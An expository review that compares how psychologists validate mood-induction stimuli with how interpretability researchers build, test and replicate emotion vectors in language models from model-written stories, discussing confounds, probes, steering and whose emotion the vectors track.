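# Validating the stimuli used to elicit internal states in language models: lessons from mood-induction research

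## Inducing moods in people and eliciting states in models

Stimulus validation is the practice of checking that a text, film clip or other input evokes the state a researcher wants to study. Psychologists have argued about how to do this since the 1960s, because many experiments on sadness, anger or joy begin by putting volunteers into that mood. Researchers who study large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, now face the same problem. They feed a model texts about an emotion, record the numbers it computes while processing them, and treat the resulting pattern as the model's representation of that emotion. Often the model under study wrote the texts itself, so the pattern may reflect not only the emotion but also the model's writing habits, a certain vocabulary, or the instruction that produced the texts.

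In both fields, a stimulus is any input a researcher gives to a person or model to evoke a particular state.

### How a mood induction experiment runs

A mood induction is a laboratory procedure meant to put a person temporarily into a chosen mood or emotion. Participants usually first report how they feel, as a baseline. The researcher then randomly assigns them to an induction, such as a sad film or a neutral one, and asks again how they feel to see whether their mood changed. Finally, participants complete an outcome measure, such as a memory test or a gambling task. If mood affects memory or gambling, the groups' results should differ.

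*Online validation of combined mood induction procedures* (Marcusson-Clavertz, Kjell and colleagues, 2019) tested an eight-minute induction of this kind on 445 people over the internet. Participants rated themselves from 0 to 4 on adjectives such as "cheerful" and "downhearted" before and after the induction. Those in the sad condition watched the father's death in *The Lion King* and then listened to Samuel Barber's *Adagio for Strings*. The happy condition used a comic song from the same film and some ballet music, and the neutral condition used a documentary about magnets and a piece by Steve Reich. Compared with the neutral condition, the sad induction raised sadness by 1.28 standard deviations and the happy one raised joviality by 1.35.

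These two figures are effect sizes. In its simplest form an effect size is

$$d = \frac{\text{mean of the induced group} - \text{mean of the comparison group}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

and the variants that psychologists write as *g* or δ are on the same scale, with corrections. By convention 0.8 already counts as large. An effect of 1.35 means that if one picks a person at random from the happy condition and another from the neutral condition, the chance is 83% that the first had the more favourable change in joviality.

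### The main families of induction

Velten (1968), in *A laboratory task for induction of mood states*, introduced the Velten mood-induction procedure. Participants read sentences about themselves and tried to feel the mood the sentences suggested. One negative sentence was "I have too many bad things in my life"; the control group read statements such as "Utah is the Beehive State". Velten asked participants about their mood and measured their writing speed, decision time and how much they talked unprompted. The group that read positive sentences wrote faster and talked more than the others.

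Velten statements are cheap and easy to standardise, but their quality varies. Marcusson-Clavertz and colleagues describe an earlier test in which students rated 84 of them, and only 52 landed in the third of the ranking (positive, neutral or negative) where the researchers had put them. Subjects vary too, and according to Clark, in *On the induction of depressed mood in the laboratory*, between 30% and 50% do not respond to the Velten procedure at all.

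Films and stories show participants someone else's situation. Music presents no situation, though researchers often add an instruction to get into the mood. In autobiographical recall, people remember an event from their own lives and try to relive it, sometimes writing it down. In imagery, they picture an event that need not have happened to them. Researchers can also stage an event in the laboratory, such as an unexpected gift, an insult, or false news about a test result. *Inducing Affective States With Success-Failure Manipulations*, a meta-analysis of staged success and failure, pooled 32 studies with 2,468 participants and found that this method reliably produces both good and bad moods.

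Each family of methods has a characteristic weakness. In *How effective are films in inducing positive and negative emotional states?*, Fernández-Aguilar, Navarro-Bravo and colleagues (2019) point out that recall and imagination are hard to standardise, since each participant supplies the material. Film clips differ in lighting, camera angle and characters as well as in emotion. Velten statements and other texts may merely prime people, bringing sad words and ideas to mind without making anyone sad. The concern about priming applies almost unchanged to language models, since most of them receive only text in these experiments.

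### How well inductions work

Westermann, Spies and colleagues (1996), in *Relative effectiveness and validity of mood induction procedures*, combined 250 effects from 11 procedures. A film or story was the most effective method for both good and bad moods, especially when the experimenter also told people to enter the mood. All other procedures were much less effective for elation. The differences were smaller for low mood, where imagination, Velten statements, music, social interaction and feedback worked about as well as a film or story presented without the instruction. Effects on behaviour were smaller than effects on what people reported, but still above zero.

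A much larger review, *The manipulation of affect* (Joseph, Chan and colleagues, 2020), followed a generation later. It covered 874 samples and 53,509 participants and found an average effect of δ = 1.32, but effects varied widely. According to the breakdown in *Inducing Positive Affect and Orientations to Happiness* (Mageras, McGinn and Quigley, 2026), the effect was 1.59 for negative inductions and 0.91 for positive ones. It was below 0.50 for jokes and for music without a mood instruction. Film with an explicit instruction again had the largest effect. For film alone, Fernández-Aguilar and colleagues found changes in pleasantness of about 1.49 for negative clips and 1.22 for positive ones across 45 studies. Mageras and colleagues' own online happiness films had an effect of only 0.43, and a sizeable share of participants reported no increase in happiness.

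Mood inductions work on average, and some work very well, but it is less clear which components produce the effect. In both large reviews, inductions were stronger when they included an instruction to feel the mood. Marcusson-Clavertz and colleagues found that adding Velten statements to a film and music worked no better than asking people to close their eyes during the music, and the closed-eyes version produced slightly more sadness. The statements had been chosen for their strong ratings, but they added no measurable effect to that of the film and music.

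### Activations, concept vectors, probes and steering

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Every token passes through a stack of layers, and at each layer the model computes a list of numbers for it, typically several thousand. This list is called the activation, and it can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each number.

A concept vector is a direction in that space which researchers take to stand for a concept. The usual way to find one is to subtract averages. For *Reading Between The Lines*, a 2026 study of simulated legal testimony, the researchers had one model (Claude Opus 4.5) write 125 stories for each of 23 emotions without naming the emotion. They then ran the stories through another model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and recorded the activations at layer 21 of 32. If $\mu_e$ is the average activation over the stories for emotion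 $e$, the vector for that emotion is

$$v_e = \mu_e - \frac{1}{23}\sum_{k=1}^{23}\mu_k ,$$

the average for that emotion minus the average for all of them. A vector of this kind is an emotion vector.

Suppose there are only two emotions, fear and calm, and each activation has two numbers. Stories about fear have an average activation of (3, 1), and stories about calm have an average of (−1, 1). The overall average is (1, 1), and subtracting this from the fear average gives a fear vector of (2, 0). The second number is zero because the two sets of stories have the same average there.

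A probe is a simple readout that scores how strongly a concept is present in an activation. The score is often a projection, meaning how far the activation lies along the concept vector. In the example, a new text with activation (2.5, 4) scores 2.5 for fear, and one with (0.5, 4) scores 0.5. In steering, the researcher adds the concept vector to the activations while the model runs and observes how the output changes. Adding (2, 0) to the second text's activation gives (2.5, 4), so the later layers receive the same input as they would for the first text.

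In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) measured emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic, and also used them to steer the model. They derived the vectors from stories the model had written. In one test of the vectors as probes, a user tells the model how many milligrams of Tylenol, a painkiller, they have just taken for back pain, and only the number changes between prompts. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the score on the "afraid" vector rises and the score on "calm" falls as the dose climbs to a dangerous level. In a steering test, the researchers asked the model to choose between pairs of activities and converted its choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rate chess players. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's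 rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303.

### Terms for judging a manipulation

Construct validity is the degree to which a manipulation or measure captures what it is named after. A sad film has construct validity if it makes people sad, and an "afraid" vector has it if it tracks fear.

Discriminant validity is evidence that a manipulation or measure does not also capture related things. This evidence is hard to get even for good inductions in people. In *The influence of an induced negative emotional state on autobiographical memory coherence*, a negative film clip raised sadness by 1.44 standard deviations, but the clips also changed the whole range of other emotions that participants rated. Joseph and colleagues found a similar coupling across the literature, where inducing a positive emotion lowers negative ones and inducing a negative emotion lowers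 positive ones.

A confound is something that varies along with the intended state and could produce the same result. Velten's original materials contain one because the positive and negative sentences are about the reader, while the neutral ones are about places like Utah. A difference between either mood group and the neutral group could therefore come from thinking about oneself.

Demand characteristics are cues that tell a subject what result the experimenter expects. Critics have long considered the Velten instruction to feel what the sentence suggests to be such a cue. A manipulation check measures whether a manipulation changed what it was meant to change. The standard example is the second mood rating in a mood induction.

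*Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (Ho, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) follows an experiment from human psychology almost step by step, and all of these terms apply to it. The researchers told a model to imagine and describe a scene that would evoke happiness, sadness, anger or anxiety, without naming the emotion, and placed the scene in the conversation as the model's own statement. As a manipulation check, the model rated how pleasant and how activated the emotion was. The outcome measure was the Iowa Gambling Task, in which a player draws 100 times from four decks and has to learn that the two with the larger immediate gains lose money in the long run.

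The check mostly succeeded, with the four emotions in roughly the regions where people place them. Discriminant validity varied by model, and the researchers left two of the six models out of the main experiment because their ratings for anger and sadness overlapped. On average, the emotion inductions had no significant effect on the gambling, although in some set-ups anger made models less sensitive to penalties. This doesn't establish that emotion matters less to a model's decisions than to a person's, because the scenes may not have changed the models' states. The check asked each model to rate the emotion expressed in a scene it had just written, which it could do without being in that state itself.

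### What the two fields share, and where they differ

The difficulty in reading that null result is common to both fields. Researchers cannot observe sadness directly in another person, or recognize it by looking at a list of several thousand numbers from inside a model. Psychologists therefore collect several indirect signs. *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, a 2025 evaluation of ways to give models emotions, lists self-reports alongside facial coding, vocal tone and heart rate. These help, but a racing heart fits fear and anger equally well. Researchers can also ask a model about its state, but the reply may be weak evidence. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, a 2026 study, researchers injected artificial pain states into models and had them choose from a list of options that included pain, calm and "nothing changed". The models did not report the pain.

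That leaves the stimulus as the basis for the label. Researchers call a mood "sadness" largely because the film was sad, and they call a direction "afraid" because the stories behind it were about fear. In the two-number example, suppose that all the fear stories took place at night and that the first number responds to darkness. The subtraction would still give (2, 0), and researchers would still call the vector "fear".

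Clean separation between a probe's categories is also inconclusive, because it shows that two sets of texts differ inside the model but not what they differ in. In *Don't Ask*, a 2026 study of numeric self-reports, probes for contrasts such as sad against happy separated their categories by 1.54 to 6.29 standard deviations in eight models. Even the smallest of these separations is larger than the average effect of 1.32 that Joseph and colleagues found for mood inductions in people. The study still added two further tests of what the probes measure, presumably because separation alone could not establish this.

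Some researchers have begun to borrow stimuli from psychology for this reason. *Whether, Not Which*, a 2026 study of how models process emotion, uses short narratives from clinical psychology that evoke an emotion by describing a situation instead of naming the emotion. Validated sets of these narratives evoke the intended emotion in people more than 80% of the time. This is good evidence that the texts work on human readers, but it doesn't show that they have the same effect on models.

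People and models differ in at least three ways that weaken the parallel, and two of these differences help the researcher who works on models. One advantage is that the researcher can run the sad text and the neutral text from an identical model state, so any difference in the activations must come from the texts. A person who has watched a sad film cannot return to exactly their earlier state, so psychologists need baselines, random assignment and many participants. Marcusson-Clavertz and colleagues also ended the neutral and negative sessions with a cheerful induction to repair participants' mood.

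Researchers can also inspect a model's activations in full, at every layer and every token, and no brain scanner comes close to this for a brain. But Stanford's Luo Lab notes in a commentary on the Anthropic study that the principles by which a language model's components work together remain unclear, even though all of the components can be inspected.

The third difference, however, is that a mood induction succeeds when the person feels the mood, and a model may have no felt state at all. Sofroniew and colleagues state that their results do not imply any subjective experience, and they did not find a lasting emotional state in the model's activity. Their vectors follow whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, including a story character's, so the model may contain nothing that corresponds to a mood lasting several minutes. A researcher who claims to have evoked "sadness"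 in a model therefore needs to specify what the word refers to.

Being able to rerun a model also changes what counts as a large sample. The 53,509 participants in the review by Joseph and colleagues differ in temperament and history, so averaging over them removes much of what is peculiar to each person. A study of a single model has only one subject, so it averages over stimuli instead. Averaging over a thousand stories removes the peculiarities of each story but not those they all share, and stories by a single author are likely to share many.

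## How an emotion vector is built from stories the model wrote

Sofroniew and colleagues derived emotion vectors for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from stories that were all written by the model itself. They recorded the model's activations as it read the stories, then computed the vectors using only averages and subtractions. Each step involves a choice that rests on an assumption about the texts or the model.

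### Writing the stories

The researchers began with a list of 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless". The list includes some words that not everyone would call emotions, such as "sleepy", "stubborn" and "safe", and many near-synonyms, such as "scared", "frightened" and "terrified". Computing one vector per word assumes that the model has a separate direction for each.

The researchers paired each emotion word with 100 topics, such as "A neighbor wants to install a fence", and asked the model for 12 one-paragraph stories per pair, for a total of 1,200 stories per emotion and 205,200 overall. Because every emotion gets the same topics, the vector for fear should not simply represent topics associated with fear, such as burglars and hospitals.

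This assumes that stories on the same topic are otherwise comparable, which is only partly true. One topic is finding a grandmother's engagement ring in a pawn shop. In a published "desperate" story on this topic, the man who spots the ring is pawning his games console because his rent check has bounced. In a "happy" one, the man has been whistling since he left home, and he buys the ring. The stories therefore differ in money trouble as well as emotion.

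The prompt required a story about a character who is feeling the emotion, without the emotion word or any direct synonym. The story had to convey the emotion through actions, bodily sensations, dialogue, thoughts and circumstances. The stories also had to vary, with a mix of first-person and third-person narration and no repeated phrases. Keeping the word "afraid" out of the stories about fear assumes that a character's behaviour and situation evoke the same concept as the word would.

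Sofroniew and colleagues justify using the model's own stories by saying that these carry "what the model views as being related to the emotion". If the aim is to find Claude's concept of fear, then Claude's idea of what a frightened person does is the relevant one. They argue similarly that any biases in a set of dialogues Claude also wrote may reflect the tendencies they want to study. This reasoning is reasonable when the question is what Claude associates with an emotion, but weaker when researchers use the vector to measure fear in text from other sources, because an association peculiar to Claude's fiction then becomes a source of error.

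To check the stories, the researchers read ten for each of 30 emotions, chosen at random, or about 0.15% of all the stories. They read none from the other 141 emotions, and they do not report how many stories passed. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write a new set of stories from the same prompt and repeated the check. Of 300 stories, 298 clearly depicted the intended emotion, and none contained the word for that emotion. One of the two failures was a "perplexed" story that depicted guilt.

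The prompt therefore seems to produce the requested emotions, although only Hollowell coded the stories. But this kind of check doesn't detect other things that vary with the emotion or recur across the stories. In four of the 60 sample stories that Sofroniew and colleagues published, a character wipes sweaty hands on their jeans. Two of these stories are about nervousness, one about guilt and one about desperation.

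### From stories to a vector

Sofroniew and colleagues fed the stories back through the model and recorded its activations at each layer. For each story, they averaged the activations over all tokens from the 50th onward, since the emotion should be apparent by then. This gives every later token equal weight, whether or not it conveys the emotion. Most of their results come from a single layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. Their tests suggest that layers near this depth represent, in abstract form, the emotion shaping the model's next words.

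They then averaged over the 1,200 stories for each emotion and subtracted the average over all 171 emotions. The subtraction removes whatever the stories have in common, such as English prose, narrative form and the constant part of Claude's style. It also removes anything all the emotions share, so this step is appropriate only if the researchers don't want to measure a general quality of being emotional. Each vector is also relative to the list, so the "afraid" vector represents the difference between fear and the average of these 171 emotion words.

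The researchers found that things unrelated to emotion could still affect the scores. To reduce this, they generated neutral dialogues in which a person asks an AI assistant about programming, history or household tasks. The prompt ruled out all emotional content, including pleasantries such as "Great question!". They recorded the model's activations on these dialogues and applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which a set of points varies most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. They took just enough of the top directions, or principal components, to explain half the variance, and removed the part of each emotion vector that lay along them.

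This step assumes that the main ways unemotional text varies have little to do with emotion. It also assumes that dialogues with an assistant vary in the same irrelevant ways as short stories, though the two kinds of text are quite different.

Write $u_e$ for the average activation $\mu_e$ of emotion $e$ minus the mean over all 171 emotions, and $p_1, \dots, p_K$ for the neutral components, each of length 1. The finished emotion vector is then

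$$v_e = u_e - \sum_{j=1}^{K} (u_e \cdot p_j)\, p_j .$$

The product $u_e \cdot p_j$ is the projection of $u_e$ onto the component $p_j$.

Suppose there are only three emotions and each activation has two numbers. Suppose also that activations on the neutral dialogues vary mainly in the second number, because it changes with sentence length. Then there is one neutral component to remove, $p_1 = (0, 1)$. The average over the three emotions in the table is (3, 3).

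| Emotion | Average activation $\mu_e$ | After subtracting the mean, $u_e$ | After removing $p_1$, $v_e$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| afraid | (6, 5) | (3, 2) | (3, 0) |
| sad | (2, 4) | (−1, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| calm | (1, 0) | (−2, −3) | (−2, 0) |

For "afraid", $u_e \cdot p_1 = 3 \times 0 + 2 \times 1 = 2$, so the last step subtracts 2 × (0, 1). This removes a confound if the second number varies only with sentence length. If it also varies with how heavy the mood is, the step removes part of the difference between sadness and calm, whose vectors now point in the same direction.

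The loss is smaller in a real model, which has thousands of dimensions. When Hollowell applied the same procedure to another model, the last step removed 18% of the variance in the vectors. Sofroniew and colleagues report that in Claude this step smoothed out some of the fluctuation from token to token, and that their qualitative findings hold without it.

### The geometry of the vectors

Psychologists often describe emotions by their valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (how intense or activated they are). To see whether Claude's vectors follow this pattern, Sofroniew and colleagues applied principal component analysis again, this time to the 171 emotion vectors. The first component explained about a quarter of the variance and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second separated serene and reflective states from angry and playful ones.

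They compared these components with human ratings from the 1970s, which covered 45 of the 171 emotion words. The first component correlated with human valence ratings at 0.81 and the second with human arousal ratings at 0.66, where 1 would be a perfect match. Related emotions also lay close together, with fear near anxiety and sadness near grief.

These correlations are high, but they are weak evidence that the vectors measure anything beyond related language. Sofroniew and colleagues call the findings unsurprising and treat them as a sanity check. They expect that a simple embedding model might show similar structure when applied to the stories, or even to the emotion words alone. Hollowell found much of the geometry, though little of the arousal dimension, in static word embeddings, which don't depend on context. A match on two broad dimensions also doesn't show that the model distinguishes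 171 emotions.

### Confounds and limitations

Sofroniew and colleagues checked for confounds from the stories in two ways. They found that, within the stories, each vector was generally most active where the text expressed the emotion or let a reader infer it. They also steered the model with the vectors while asking it "What just happened?", and it did not recount events from the stories. They conclude that the vectors mainly represent emotion concepts, but add that some dataset confounds probably remain. The checks support this conclusion, since they make it unlikely that a vector stores particular plots. But neither check would detect a detail the model habitually writes, such as a character wiping sweaty palms, because it occurs exactly where a story expresses the emotion.

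Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that the method assumes each emotion corresponds to a single direction in activation space. That may not suit blended emotions well, and a single direction doesn't record which character has the emotion. That information might be in combinations of directions, or in the stored results that the model looks up from earlier tokens. The researchers cannot be certain that the vectors capture "all or only the emotion concepts we intend". They expect the broad findings to hold for other models, but the details may vary with a model's family, size and training.

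One limitation is that vectors derived from stories "may be biased toward stereotypical or explicit expressions of emotion". The prompt makes this likely because it requires each story to convey the emotion clearly. Fear that a character barely shows, or that a reader could mistake for irritation, will be rare in these stories.

### Rebuilding the method on other models

Anthropic released neither the stories nor the code, so other researchers had to generate their own stories from the published prompt or a similar one. Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, replaced Claude with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta. Hollowell kept Claude as the writer of the stories and changed only the model that read them. Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, had two small open models each write a set of stories, then gave both sets to both models.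 Another rebuild, *Gemotions*, used 171,000 stories and a larger Gemma model.

| Study | Writer of the stories | Reader | Stories per emotion | Neutral texts | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,200 | not stated | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Hong | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 1,200 | 200 | not reported | not reported |
| Hollowell | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemma 2 27B (base) | 1,200 | 500 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
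| Van der Ben and colleagues | Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B | both models | 9 | 40 | 0.72 to 0.83 (best layer) | 0.17 to 0.45 (best layer) |

Hong tested the Llama vectors on 12 short scenarios that imply an emotion without naming it. The intended emotion scored highest of the 12 candidates in nine scenarios, compared with six in an earlier run that used 50 stories per emotion. This suggests that using more stories helps, although the number of emotions also rose from 30 to 171 between the runs. Changing a number in a prompt to make a situation more or less alarming moved the scores in the expected direction in 19 of 24 cases. However, steering changed Llama's preferences in the opposite direction from Claude's.

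The report has some inconsistencies. It counts nine of its eleven criteria as passed, but its results table shows ten. It mentions vectors for "soothed", "repulsed" and "revolted", none of which is on Anthropic's list. It also gives cosine similarities between −1.5 and 2.0, although a cosine must lie between −1 and 1, so these must be scores on some other scale. These problems don't undermine the direction of the trends, but the report is better evidence that the method roughly works on a small model than for any particular number.

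Hollowell's more careful replication used a base model, which has been trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 205,200 new stories for the replication from the original prompt. Hollowell used every setting that Anthropic had disclosed and did not tune them to make the results match Anthropic's. The first component explained 26.7% of the variance, almost the same share as in Claude. The correlation with human valence ratings was 0.72, lower than Claude's 0.81, but with only 45 words, its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.54 to 0.85 and includes Claude's value.

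Hollowell does not count arousal as replicated, although its correlation of 0.67 looks like an even closer match. Arousal consistently matched the second component only from layer 27 of 46 onward, and only with the full list of emotions. With random subsets of 27 emotions, the median correlation fell to 0.43. The number of emotions on the list therefore affects whether the method finds an arousal dimension.

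Hollowell also ran the vectors over 47,274 documents unrelated to the stories. The highest-scoring passages mostly fitted the emotion, though a patent for a combustion engine ranked near the top for both "desperate" and "surprised". The single highest-scoring token was less informative, because for 52.6% of the vectors it was a number, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word such as "the". Eight of the ten vectors in the joy family scored highest on the same token, a digit in a placeholder that had replaced someone's name. The vectors are thus better at finding emotional passages than at distinguishing closely related emotions.

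Because Gemma had not written the stories it read, the valence dimension cannot depend on a model reading its own writing. But Claude wrote the stories in both studies, so any habits in its fiction appear in both. Hollowell therefore limits the claim to how Gemma represents emotion "as Claude renders it in fiction".

Van der Ben and colleagues also varied which model wrote the stories, on a much smaller scale. Valence appeared whichever model had written them. Arousal reached 0.41 and 0.45 in the two models when they read Gemma's stories, but only 0.21 and 0.17 when they read those by Apertus. The paper reports the best result from any layer, which gives higher numbers than a layer fixed in advance would. Its published formula does not subtract the mean over emotions. This should not affect the geometry, since principal component analysis normally subtracts the mean itself, but a probe built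 this way would also respond to whatever all the stories share.

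## A depicted emotion, a recognised emotion and the model's own state

A story about a frightened man depicts fear. A reader may recognise the fear, and may also become frightened. In daily life, recognition and feeling tend to go together, since a situation that looks frightening usually frightens people. But people often recognise an emotion in art without feeling it.

Depicted and recognised emotions can differ too. For *CAREBench* (2026), a test of how well language models understand emotion, people labelled their own emotions in 1,000 short accounts of events. For 500 of these, five other people each inferred the emotions from the text. These readers chose fewer emotions overall and rated the negative ones as slightly less intense.

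An emotion vector is named after the emotion depicted in the stories used to derive it, and the activations show, at most, that the model recognised that emotion. Neither the label nor the activations establish anything about the state of the assistant, the character a chat model replies as.

### Perceived and felt emotion in music

Music psychologists call the emotion that a piece seems to express *perceived emotion*, and the emotion it produces in the listener *felt emotion*. In 2002, the psychologist Alf Gabrielsson set out four possible relations between them, which *Locus of emotion influences psychophysiological reactions to music* summarises. Listeners may feel what the music expresses, they may feel the opposite, the two emotions may have no systematic relation, or they may have no relation at all.

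Kawakami, Furukawa and colleagues (2013), in *Sad music induces pleasant emotion*, measured both kinds of emotion in 44 people, 17 of them musicians. Each participant heard a piano excerpt of about 30 seconds in a minor-key and a major-key version. The researchers chose pieces that nobody in the group knew, so that personal memories would not affect the results. Participants rated 62 words and phrases from 0 to 4, once for perceived emotion and once for felt emotion. Statistical analysis sorted the words into four groups, and three of these showed a difference for the minor-key music:

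| Group of words | Perceived | Felt |
|---|---|---|
| Tragic (such as "gloomy", "miserable") | 2.50 | 2.08 |
| Romantic (such as "fascinated", "in love") | 1.04 | 1.31 |
| Blithe (such as "merry", "animated") | 0.24 | 0.40 |

Sad music made people feel sad, but less than the ratings of perceived emotion would suggest, and it also gave them some pleasure. But the measure of perceived emotion is open to question. In a pilot study, people with little musical experience had trouble saying what emotion the music conveyed, so the researchers asked how "normal people" would feel when listening to it. The study therefore compares people's own feelings with their predictions of other people's, and part of the gap could come from a belief that others react more strongly.

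Other studies find a similar pattern. *Emotion felt by the listener and expressed by the music* (Schubert, 2013) reviewed 16 comparisons and found that ratings of felt emotion were frequently equal to or lower than ratings of expressed emotion. The gap was smaller for music that listeners had chosen themselves. *Emotion perceived and emotion felt* (Kallinen and Ravaja, 2006) had 32 people rate the emotion they perceived and the emotion they felt for 12 pieces, and found that the two were generally similar.

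Perceived emotion is therefore a fair guide to felt emotion, though it often overstates what listeners feel. According to *The Emotion-to-Music Mapping Atlas (EMMA)*, a database of emotional music, 75% of the relevant earlier studies had listeners rate perceived rather than felt emotion. The "sad" excerpts from these studies are known to sound sad, but how they make listeners feel is mostly untested.

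### From a character's emotion to the assistant's state

Suppose that the "desperate" vector of Sofroniew and colleagues really does track the desperation of characters in stories, and that it becomes active while Claude is working on a difficult programming task. Concluding that the assistant is in a desperate state requires at least four more premises:

1. While the model writes as the assistant, the vector reflects the assistant's emotion and not the user's.
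2. The activity is specific to the assistant, and is not something the model computes for any speaker.
3. The activity persists between the words that express the emotion.
4. The activity changes the assistant's behaviour roughly as desperation would change a person's.

How many of these premises are needed depends on the claim. Sofroniew and colleagues say that Claude has "functional emotions", meaning patterns of expression and behaviour modelled on those of people under the influence of an emotion. That claim needs only the premise about whose emotion the vector reflects and the premise about behaviour. The claim that the assistant is sad in the way a participant is sad after a mood induction needs all four. Even all four would not establish that the assistant feels anything.

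Hollowell found much of the vectors' geometry in a base model, which has no assistant character that could have the emotions, so the geometry does not support any of these premises.

### Whose emotion the vectors follow

Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight prompts in which the user's emotion should differ from the assistant's. In one, the user says that AI systems make them nervous. In another, the user plans to drive through the night after more than 24 hours without sleep. The researchers read the emotion scores at the punctuation mark that ends the user's message and at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply.

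The scores at these two points correlated weakly (r = 0.11). The "loving" score rose substantially at the colon in all eight cases, whatever the user had expressed. The researchers then let the model write the first 20 tokens of each reply and averaged the scores over them. These averages had a correlation of 0.87 with scores at the colon and 0.59 with scores at the end of the user's message. Squaring the correlations shows that scores at the colon account for about 76% of the variation in the reply scores, and scores at the end of the user's message for about 35%.

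If these three correlations all came from the same set of scores, the user's last token and the colon would together have to account for at least 98% of the variation in the reply's scores. That is implausibly high, so the correlations probably come from different sets of scores. Eight prompts is also a small sample, but the difference between 0.87 and 0.59 is large and supports the premise that the vectors follow the assistant's emotion on the assistant's turn.

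But the result has a simpler explanation than an emotional state. A language model predicts the next words, so it has to represent warmth just before a warm reply begins. Similarly, a novelist about to write an angry line has anger in mind but isn't necessarily angry.

Studies of smaller models also find that recognising an emotion and expressing it are separate. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) used a probe on a three-billion-parameter Llama model to identify the category of the user's emotion, with 63.6% accuracy. Yet in 77% of examples the reply matched that emotion less closely than the user's message did, with the largest shifts for "angry" and "furious". *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) added short instructions such as "You are very emotional" and found that a single line could greatly change the emotional style of the replies. A probe that predicts the tone of a reply may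 therefore be detecting an instruction about style.

Even on the user's turn, the vectors can reflect the danger the user is in, not just the emotion the user expresses. In a variant of the Tylenol test, the user feels great because the pain is gone and asks for help getting more. The "terrified" score in the later layers is higher when the dose is 8,000 mg than when it is 1,000 mg, although the user expresses only relief.

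#### Present-speaker and other-speaker vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues next looked for vectors specific to a particular character. Claude wrote dialogues between a human and an AI assistant in which each speaker had a randomly assigned emotion. For example, an excited human might talk to a melancholy assistant. For every emotion, the researchers computed four vectors, one for each combination of whose emotion it was and whose turn the activations came from.

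The four vectors formed two pairs. The vector for the assistant's emotion on the assistant's turn was very similar to the one for the human's emotion on the human's turn, and these are called *present-speaker* vectors. The two vectors for the emotion of whoever was not speaking also resembled each other, and these are called *other-speaker* vectors. The present-speaker and other-speaker vectors for the same emotion were nearly orthogonal. The original story vectors were closer to the present-speaker vectors.

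Neither kind of vector is specific to the assistant. When the researchers replaced "Human" and "Assistant" with "Person 1" and "Person 2", they got very similar vectors. A present-speaker vector thus applies to whoever is talking, rather like the word "I". This is evidence against the premise that the activity belongs to the assistant in particular, though it doesn't rule out the assistant having an emotion on its own turns.

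The two kinds of vector have different effects when used for steering. After the greeting "Hi, Claude", adding the present-speaker vector for "afraid" made the model plead for help, while adding the other-speaker vector made it reassure someone else that they were safe. Other-speaker vectors also seem to include a reaction to the emotion, since the present-speaker vectors closest to the vector for "the other speaker is angry" were "sorry", "guilty" and "docile".

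The dialogues limit what this search could find, because the prompt gave both speakers the same kind of instruction and required the emotions of both to be very clear. Such dialogues are better suited to finding what speakers have in common than to finding something peculiar to Claude in its ordinary conversations. Sofroniew and colleagues say they cannot rule out having missed assistant-specific representations.

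There is some evidence that other models have a more self-related representation. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) used short sentences instead of stories to derive a direction for pain in 25 open models. Half of their 200 core sentences described physical, psychological, social, moral or cognitive pain, and the rest described things such as fear, anger or harmless bodily sensations. They added "I feel:" to each sentence and recorded the activations at the colon.

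They then applied the direction to longer conversations, where it responded when someone directed harm at the model but not when the model observed a user's suffering. Directions for fear and negative emotion showed the opposite pattern. The researchers had used the same "I feel:" ending for all of these directions, so the ending alone can't explain the difference.

This is better evidence than anything in the Claude study for a representation tied to the assistant. However, the model could still be recognising that the character it is playing is under attack. Conversations that threaten a model also probably use different vocabulary from those in which a user is suffering.

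### The failed search for a lasting state

A person who has just received terrible news remains sad while reading a cheerful sentence. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a similarly persistent signal of the speaker's emotion in Claude, one present at every token, even where the emotion was irrelevant. Their story vectors had not shown one, so they made new stimuli in which a speaker's feelings could differ from their words.

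The researchers used 15 emotions and five kinds of dialogue. Each dialogue began with a preamble describing a character's emotional state, and the prompts for writing these preambles required that the emotion be named or stated. The researchers recorded activations on that character's turns and trained a logistic regression classifier, which weights the numbers in an activation to choose among the 15 emotions. They trained it on all five kinds of dialogue together and held out 10% of the data for testing. Random guessing would be right 6.7% of the time.

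| Kind of dialogue | What the character says | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Naturally expressed | Words that fit the emotion | 71.3% |
| Hidden | Words that show a different emotion | 76.0% |
| Neutral topic | Lines from a ready-made, unemotional dialogue | 38.6% |
| Story writing | A story whose characters have a different emotion | 76.0% |
| Discussing others | Remarks about someone else's emotion | 82.6% |

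These figures alone are not enough to show that the researchers had found a lasting emotional state. The classifier did well even when the character's words gave no sign of the emotion, but it failed when they ran it on a large collection of natural documents. The highest-scoring passages contained little discernible emotion, and the scores were very low overall. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that the classifier may have overfitted, learning peculiarities of the training dialogues instead of a general sign of emotion.

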